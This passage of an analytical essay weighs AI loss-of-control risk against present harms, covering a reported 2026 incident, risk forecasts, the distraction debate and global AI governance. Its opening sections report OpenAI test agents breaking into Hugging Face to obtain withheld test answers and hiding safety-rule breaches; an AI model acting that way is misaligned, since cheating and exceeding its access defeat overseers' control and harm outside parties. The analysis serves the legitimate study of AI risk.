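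The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts much of this. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation of the event and the immediate lesson. The panel is more concerned that training can leave agents with goals their developers never chose, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. In Bengio's account, people can lose control when an agent has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to act on it and works in an environment that fails to prevent this. Better security addresses only the environment, and it may stop working once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers milder explanations, including disabled guardrails, a possibly botched test and AI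 systems' long history of cheating on benchmarks. It concludes that describing the event as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point.

Both explanations can be right. Careless security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them went looking for answers they were not supposed to have. Tucker and colleagues attribute that behavior to the pressure of a fixed goal with no honest way to reach it, which is roughly what safety researchers mean by misalignment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should be held responsible. The critics have a strong case here, because OpenAI chose the training, the access and the monitoring, and a misaligned model does not excuse ignoring employees' warnings. But liability has limits, since some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover, as the panel's brief notes.

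Some of the evidence depends little on the dispute over language. Investigators can count how many agents attacked Hugging Face without deciding whether any of them had intentions. Claims about sacrifice depend much more on how people interpret the messages.

### A gap in the central argument

Agents that hack a company for test answers are a long way from agents that take power over humanity. Thorstad argues that the usual case for catastrophe does not cover the distance, because it runs together three different claims:

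- Goal realization: certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Of the three claims, only catastrophic goal pursuit supports the fear of disaster, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An AI agent with several goals might also find power useful but not be willing to sacrifice everything else to get it.

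Misalignment alone would not make an AI system catastrophic. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything lost. Thorstad points out that many known examples of misaligned goals, such as the agent that hoarded keys, come from very simple systems. Language models understand human instructions and morality much better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, the model rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

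Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to keep their options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, or stay on and later choose one of three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and shutting down comes first in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on. If staying on led to nine other outcomes instead of three, it would be better in 90 per cent of rankings.

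Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not establish that AI systems would pursue their goals in catastrophic ways either. The small example counts every ranking equally, whereas training makes some goals far more likely than others. Also, an agent that prefers to stay switched on does not necessarily want to rule anyone.

Thorstad's argument is strong against the claim that advanced AI will almost inevitably seek to take over, but it is weaker as reassurance. GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can explain why a plan is wrong, but the same model may still carry out a similar plan when working on a task. Anthropic found models much newer than GPT-4o that would take harmful actions. The catastrophic claim is also about "a wide range" of agents, while a few might be enough to cause a disaster. How likely that is depends on how rare such agents would be and how many systems companies build,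 and nobody knows either number.

In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents sought access to other systems because it would help them with a task. This is consistent with goal pursuit, but it is not an example of catastrophic goal pursuit. Thorstad's criticism also mostly doesn't apply to passive loss of control, because people can hand too much control to systems that never seek power.

### Forecasts and their spread

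Thorstad examines the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability that each step would happen by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% | Strong, and growing |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Strong: companies are competing to do so |
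| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Real failures, but disagreement about how they will scale |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | Break-ins for narrow purposes; the rest is a forecast |
| This grows into the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% | Forecast |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Mostly a moral judgement |

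The product of these estimates is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent in 2022. If the first two steps are now certain and the other estimates stay the same, the result is about 10 per cent. The total is very sensitive to the estimates in the middle of the table. If a reader persuaded by Thorstad cuts the chance of power-seeking from 65 to 5 per cent, the original total falls to about 0.4 per cent.

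Surveys produce a similar spread. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. A disaster can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from all causes combined, so the wording of the question probably affected the answers a great deal.

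In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the narrower question of how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 0.38 per cent. Months of debate did little to bring the groups closer together. Superforecasters also gave about a 2 per cent chance, and experts about 9 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is evidence that both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged the danger.

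Individual experts disagree even more. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers it less likely than extinction by an asteroid.

All these figures predate the 2026 incidents. The UN panel did not add its own, and its brief concludes that no reliable estimate is available. According to the press release, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That seems the right way to read the figures. They vary too much for a government to use them to decide how much to spend on prevention, but even the superforecasters' figure, about 1 in 260, is a high probability for the end of humanity.

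### Is loss of control still a long-term risk?

Booth reports that observers called the Hugging Face attack the first real-world case of loss of control. By the usual definition, the loss of control was partial, because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and the company failed to stop them for weeks, but it could stop them once it understood what was happening.

By most of Prunkl and Whittlestone's measures, this kind of incident is now near-term. It resembles the classic long-term risk only in how extreme a later version might be. It therefore makes sense to treat break-ins by AI agents as a present security problem and to reserve "long-term" for an irreversible loss of control. People who dismiss human extinction as science fiction still have good reason to want OpenAI to monitor its tests.

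The incidents do not show that agents try to gain lasting power, since those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test. They also do not show how the behaviour will change as models improve. More capable models may interpret their instructions more accurately, or they may get better at hiding what they do. The most serious cases came from tests of hacking ability with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often the models on sale would do the same.

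## Does attention to long-term risks come at the expense of present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. Parliaments, newspapers and funders have limited time and money, so what they spend on a possible catastrophe may come at the expense of people whom AI systems already harm. Someone can therefore accept the whole case for worrying about loss of control and still think people talk about it too much. In 2023 many people confidently asserted or denied the hypothesis, but few tested it.

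### The quarrel of 2023

The March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of large language models, such as the prejudices they absorb from their training data. The four researchers rejected the letter within days. They argued that the harms of AI came from the companies building and selling it now, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers instead of imagined digital minds.

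In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics were suspicious of the warning from these executives because their companies were selling the technology.

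*Nature* responded in June with the editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the debate, and compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

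Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, and Matthew Connolly replied in a letter to the journal that October. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) then turned the reply into a general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of the paper's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in cold weather. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

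Price suggests that the highest acceptable risk for a danger to the whole human species is that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly 1 in 10 million. The comparison is deliberately crude, but it implies that anyone who wants to set the risk aside has to show that it is extremely unlikely, and that governments can have reason to take it seriously without proof that it is likely. Even the superforecasters' estimate for human extinction, about 1 in 260, is far above Price's limit.

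One objection is that any far-fetched story would then deserve attention if it were terrible enough. Price accepts that this can be a problem in general but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss existential risk, but it doesn't determine how much money or time the risk should get. It also doesn't refute the editorial's factual claim, since a correct warning can still draw attention away from other problems. Price thinks regulators should deal with both kinds of risk together, partly because decisions made now can limit later choices. Evidence can help show whether they manage to do so.

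### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from the *Nature* editorial, interviews and opinion pieces. Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
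- It leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The other premise is that any talk that has these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the risks, were also prominent in debates about their industries. AI companies also talk about present problems when these damage their reputation.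 In 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline.

Swoboda and colleagues point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses.

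This evidence is now dated. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and in 2025 Newsom signed a frontier AI law that addresses catastrophic risks. The EU postponed its rules on biased hiring tools but not those aimed at loss of control, which looks like what critics predicted. However, legislators gave practical reasons for the delay, and the law that introduced it also banned AI systems that undress people in photographs.

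The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so that one risk can gain only if another loses. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about the dangers of AI in one year, 5 about extinction and the rest about present harms. The next year it publishes 200, 30 of them about extinction. The share of articles about present harms has fallen from 95 to 85 per cent, but their number has risen from 95 to 170. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could cite the share and critics could cite the number. But the hypothesis is about how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction, and neither figure shows that.

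Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, so not all of them are neutral.

A critic also doesn't need all four effects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises a simpler version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In this version, concern about unlikely disasters uses up limited money, talent and attention, so people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups, have to wait. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice".

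### Do companies use distant risks to avoid regulation?

There is some evidence that it does. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The following month, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. These actions are consistent with wanting rules for future products but fewer duties on present ones.

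*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the charge further by treating the existential-risk narrative as ideology. It argues that the narrative distracts from an AI investment bubble and from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data. Critics of OpenAI made a narrower complaint after the attack on Hugging Face, warning that talk of "rogue" agents could hide managers' bad decisions.

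Companies that oppose regulation can also argue that long-term risks distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticised the focus on existential risk. A firm might prefer to talk about extinction when its chatbot gives biased answers, but about bias when it faces a new law on dangerous models.

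OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic AI risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Their opposition suggests that talk of catastrophe does not protect companies from regulation, since it led to a bill they did not want. OpenAI also had reasons to discourage discussion of risk. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from raising safety concerns with the authorities.

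Companies have more direct ways to avoid regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the technology lobby's power in Washington and new campaign groups that aim to elect legislators who would not regulate AI. Such groups do not depend on whether voters fear extinction or bias, or fear AI at all.

At least one company has asked for rules on future systems while resisting rules on present ones, but there is little evidence that the industry as a whole promotes fear of extinction to escape regulation. Whatever the industry's motives, a warning that benefits a company might still be true, and even a sincere warning might make people lose interest in bias.

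### What happens when people read about catastrophe?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the hypothesis on individuals in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their predictions beforehand. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

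Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about catastrophe differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

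| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about catastrophe made participants somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the first study, the headlines even made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

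Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 supports the distraction hypothesis. People in that study who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold after the correction (p = 0.051). There was no such fall in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate more statements. Its published figures imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the change, so any real drop among those participants was probably small. But Study 3 included only Americans, while half of the people in Study 2 were British, so a drop among British readers remains possible.

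Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He no longer believed the political version either, because campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety had often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate.

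The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect readers' opinions in the short term, but they cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also give every danger a ten, whereas a minister with one slot in the parliamentary timetable has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

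### Two research communities

If safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, they may pull policymakers in different directions. To measure how separate the two groups are, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 keywords, and had a language model remove those that were not mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers. They classified papers and authors by the keywords that appeared, so "reward hacking" counted towards safety and "algorithmic bias" towards ethics.

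They then calculated homophily, the tendency to work with similar people. They linked every two authors who had written a paper together and worked out what share of the links joined two people from the same camp. The answer was 83.1 per cent. Out of every 1,000 links, the published percentages fit a pattern like this:

| Link between | Number |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 469 |
| Two ethics researchers | 362 |
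| One of each | 169 |

The overall figure counts the 831 links between researchers in the same camp. Of the 638 links that involve a safety researcher, 469, or 73.5 per cent, are between two safety researchers. The equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent. If people in this example had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half of the links would have been between people in the same camp.

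The divide is real, but "safety" and "ethics" are less distinct than the headline figure makes them appear. The network included only authors with at least two papers, and 51 per cent of them had work that matched keywords from both lists. Under the paper's strict labels, a purely safety researcher and a purely ethics researcher could never have written together, because a joint paper counts towards both their scores. The cross-camp links must therefore depend on a looser way of sorting authors, and a different dividing line might give a different percentage.

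In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps to 5 per cent of papers, but their detailed results concern authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that 88.1 per cent passed through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Almost all of this concentration therefore arises because a few people write with many others, rather than because of the divide.

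Distances between researchers show a similar pattern. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. But they connect only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

None of this shows that the two fields compete. Researchers in two fields may seldom write papers together even if neither field takes money from the other. The sample contained 2,959 purely ethics papers and 2,874 purely safety papers, so ethics research has not disappeared, though it might have grown faster without a rival. The study also leaves out journals, most company reports and preprints, where much of the newest safety work appears.

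Roytburg and Miller believe the divide carries over into policy, and they criticise international safety reports for largely neglecting bias. They overstate the neglect, since the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio's group published in January 2025, had a section on bias.

Experts as a group do not put either near-term or severe risks clearly ahead of the other. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for the period from 2025 to 2030. If their choices had been spread evenly, 12.5 per cent of the experts would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5 per cent, disinformation with 22.1 per cent and dangerous capabilities with 21.6 per cent. These totals don't show whether individual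 experts chose mostly near-term or mostly severe risks.

### News coverage

News coverage of harms from AI focuses more on societal risks than on existential ones. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles on these harms, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles, discrimination and bias in 13 per cent, and existential risks in 7.2 per cent. Environmental harm was the least covered of the six categories, at 1.9 per cent.

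Right-leaning outlets covered extinction in 9.1 per cent of their articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 per cent. The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In the United States, right-leaning outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36.1 per cent of their articles compared with 24.9 per cent for left-leaning outlets. But right-leaning outlets often complained that AI systems were unfair to conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant Black woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

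These figures show how coverage was divided, but not whether stories about extinction replaced others. The researchers could not collect paywalled articles, which include a good deal of what politicians read. Both samples also end in October 2024, before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

### Money and legislators' time

Funding figures from 2023 don't support the fear that money would quickly move away from present harms. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. The foundation also gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms.

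But foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions probably predate the extinction statement. The grants also don't show how much the two organisations would have received if that year's debate had been only about bias. They do rule out an immediate collapse in the organisations' funding.

Evidence about legislators is more recent. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from all 18 American state AI committees that had published one. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, when the debate about extinction was most intense. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 per cent of them and misinformation in 44 per cent, close to the 70 and 46 per cent in a large collection of academic work on AI risks. None of the 18 discussed the risk of AI pursuing its own goals.

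The promise of AI is more likely than long-term risks to have distracted these committees from present harms. They discussed benefits in more depth than risks in one sector after another. Migineishvili and colleagues scored the depth of discussion, and for government services, benefits received 83 per cent of the possible points and risks 58 per cent. For agriculture, the committees mentioned no risks.

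Present harms can also crowd out one another. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers debates on AI and work in 33 parliaments. Job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1 per cent of what members said about threats, while control over workers made up 19.5 per cent. When members discussed regulation and restrictions, they focused most on copyright and protection for the creative industries, not on software that manages employees. Workers managed by algorithms might reasonably feel neglected in favour of other present harms, rather than extinction risk. The study covers only debates about work, so it doesn't show how much time parliaments spend on other risks.

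The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is the best example of existential risk dominating an official agenda, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with related subjects. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on the loss of local habitats. That is reasonable, although misinformation is a present harm that also crosses borders. If the summit did push present harms aside, it did not do so for long, because later summits turned to jobs, access and development.

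### Do present harms crowd out severe ones?

People who fear a catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that governments are too busy with today's problems to prepare for worse ones. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that experts already know enough to reduce much of the risk but that policymakers aren't listening. The essay estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, though this is one campaigner's guess and is not based on a survey.

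None of the state committee reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, which supports this worry more than it supports the distraction hypothesis. But the committees' main tasks were to find out how AI could help the state's economy and public services, and how to use it responsibly, so they had an obvious reason to look at present uses first. Most of the reports also came out before the break-ins of 2026, and committees might have started discussing the risk since then.

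A second version of the worry is that tests for present harms can give false reassurance. A regulator might check a new model for racist answers and dangerous medical advice, find none and approve it, although nobody has checked whether people could still control its successors. Some people who want to halt advanced AI development argue that fixing individual faults can make matters worse, because it makes the models easier to sell. This is possible, but the remedy would be for regulators to add the missing test rather than ignore the faults.

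Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about catastrophe made people care less about present harms. They did not test whether reading about bias reduced people's concern about catastrophe, so their results don't address the worry that present harms get too much attention.

### Which warnings move the public?

Some campaigners now think talking about present risks is the best way to gain support for action on severe ones. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes and repeatedly showed participants four at a time. Each time, participants had to choose the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments used rating scales, which don't require people to choose.

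Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also found that people in the United States and elsewhere showed little interest in searching for "AI regulation" through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, but searches rose in August 2025 after news reports about a teenager who had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot.

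The researchers are open about being advocates who want to mobilise the public, and several work for campaigning organisations. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could pull down its score. A line about an AI therapist did so badly that it accounted for the mental health theme's low average. The ranking is also relative, so existential risk may still have persuaded some people even though it was less persuasive than jobs. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, not up to the government to act.

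A longer argument may change people's views more than a slogan does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among 89 people who answered before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

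The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, and there was no comparison group, so we can't infer much about the wider public from the event. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that people can't engage with extinction. Newcomers can evidently find the case convincing when they spend an evening on it, though most voters will only see a sentence or two about it.

If the approach Trippenbach and colleagues recommend works, attention to present harms would help people who worry about severe ones. Parents who are angry about chatbots might support independent testing of all powerful models. But they might instead be satisfied with age checks and parental controls, which would protect children but do nothing about agents that break into other companies' computers. The message test can't show which is more likely, because it measured people's willingness to act, not what outcome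 they would accept.

It is also unclear whether years of warnings have made the public more or less afraid. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60 per cent across polls. A 2026 essay called *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Both rely at least partly on polling by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, so different questions may explain the gap. The foundation polled five countries in June 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and people's answers may have changed since.

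## Does the lack of consensus produce the rival agendas?

Governments disagree about which AI risks should take priority, and no common body exists to settle the question. The lack of such a body may cause the disagreement, but the disagreement could equally prevent governments from creating one, or something else could explain both.

| Hypothesis | Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | With no common body, every forum picks its own risks | A government stresses different risks in different forums, and a common forum brings priorities closer together |
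| Disagreement | Governments cannot build a common body because they disagree about risks | Governments that agree about risks build bodies together, and those that refuse say the body has the wrong priorities |
| AI economy | A country's place in the AI economy shapes both its priorities and its willingness to accept common rules | Countries without computing power put access first in every forum, and countries with leading AI companies resist outside control |

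More than one of these hypotheses can be true, but they have different remedies. If the forum hypothesis is right, a stronger UN body would help governments agree on priorities. If disagreement is the obstacle, governments need better evidence about the risks before they negotiate. If the AI economy matters most, neither remedy will achieve much unless the countries that have computing power and skills share them.

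### What fifteen institutions stand for

The scoring exercise by Guey and colleagues gives some idea of how priorities vary between forums. Its main subject is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and founded in Shanghai a year later. The researchers read a text from each of fifteen institutions and agreements, looking for seven families of principles. They gave each family 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much the text emphasised it, and combined five of the seven into an index:

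orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest score the formula allows. The paper gives only each text's total, but a text can reach −2.0 only with full marks for rights and safety and zero for the other three. Several combinations would produce WAICO's score of +2.0, and the table shows two of them.

| | Sovereignty | Development | Openness | Rights | Safety | Index |
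|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 |
| WAICO, if its text ignores safety | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| WAICO, if its text gives safety full weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +2.0 |

The last row is quite plausible, because the action plan China published with its WAICO proposal lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. A high score therefore doesn't have to mean indifference to safety.

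The formula is also lopsided, with three principles on the positive side and two on the negative, so a text that gave all five full weight would score +1.0. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics also scores +1.0, even though the study describes UNESCO's approach as rooted in human rights.

| Score | Institution or agreement |
|---|---|
| +2.0 | WAICO as proposed; statement by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies |
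| +1.5 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative; African Union strategy |
| +1.0 | UNESCO recommendation |
| 0.0 | UN Panel and Global Dialogue; guide by ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc |
| −0.5 | Seoul Declaration |
| −1.0 | Bletchley Declaration; Global Partnership on AI; OECD principles; network of AI safety institutes |
| −1.5 | G7 Hiroshima Process; Council of Europe convention |
| −2.0 | EU AI Act |

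The index puts rights and safety on the same side, so it cannot separate near-term risks from long-term ones. The Bletchley Declaration concentrates on frontier AI, while the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, is built around human rights and shared democratic values, yet both score −1.0. A text about biased hiring tools would move in the same direction on the index as one about agents that escape their developers. The index does separate managing the risks of AI from widening access to it. Access is a third agenda that is mostly missing from the debate over near-term and long-term risks.

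Forums differ, as the forum hypothesis predicts, but their scores are also related to who their members are. All eight Western-led bodies have negative scores, and none of the other seven does. If each forum had developed its agenda independently, its score would have little to do with its membership. Forums with the same kind of membership rule can also have very different scores. Among regional organisations, for example, the EU scores −2.0 and the African Union +1.5. Who the members are therefore seems to matter more than how the forum admits them, which favours the AI-economy hypothesis. However, the richer members in this sample are also mostly democracies and American allies, so the scores cannot show whether wealth or politics explains the pattern.

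The study has limits beyond the lack of an independent check on its scoring. It covers fifteen of more than a hundred cases, and the researchers chose the two sides of the index in advance instead of deriving them from the texts. They also compare very different kinds of documents. A law for companies in the European market has little reason to discuss computing power in Africa, while a founding statement can promise much more. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which matters a little in a study of a Chinese government project, but they have published their data, so anyone can rescore the texts.

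### WAICO after the signing

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Twelve were Asian and ten African, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Venezuela and Cuba. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed at the end of July, among them Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported.

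WAICO has grown faster than some observers expected. In May, Basu (2026) wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. Dozens have done so since, but WAICO still includes only about a fifth of UN members.

Guey and colleagues had made three predictions before the signing, so that others could test their reading of WAICO:

- Its members would mostly be developing countries that are absent from Western-led bodies. This is broadly right, and no major Western economy has joined.
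- It would set no political test for membership. The mix of members fits this, since it includes both Brazil, a democracy, and Belarus, a dictatorship.
- Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. At least two do, Brazil and Serbia.

These results fit the AI-economy hypothesis, but they would look much the same if countries were choosing between China and the United States for reasons unrelated to AI.

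India is the clearest exception. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an article in India's World, reports that India sent officials to the Shanghai conference but is the only founding BRICS country that did not join WAICO. The article attributes this to poor relations with China and worries about Chinese influence over critical technologies. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, warns that India risks isolation by staying out. India's stated priorities are close to WAICO's, since the summit it hosted in February was mostly about access. Its place in the AI economy helps explain what it wants from AI governance, but not which institutions it chooses to join.

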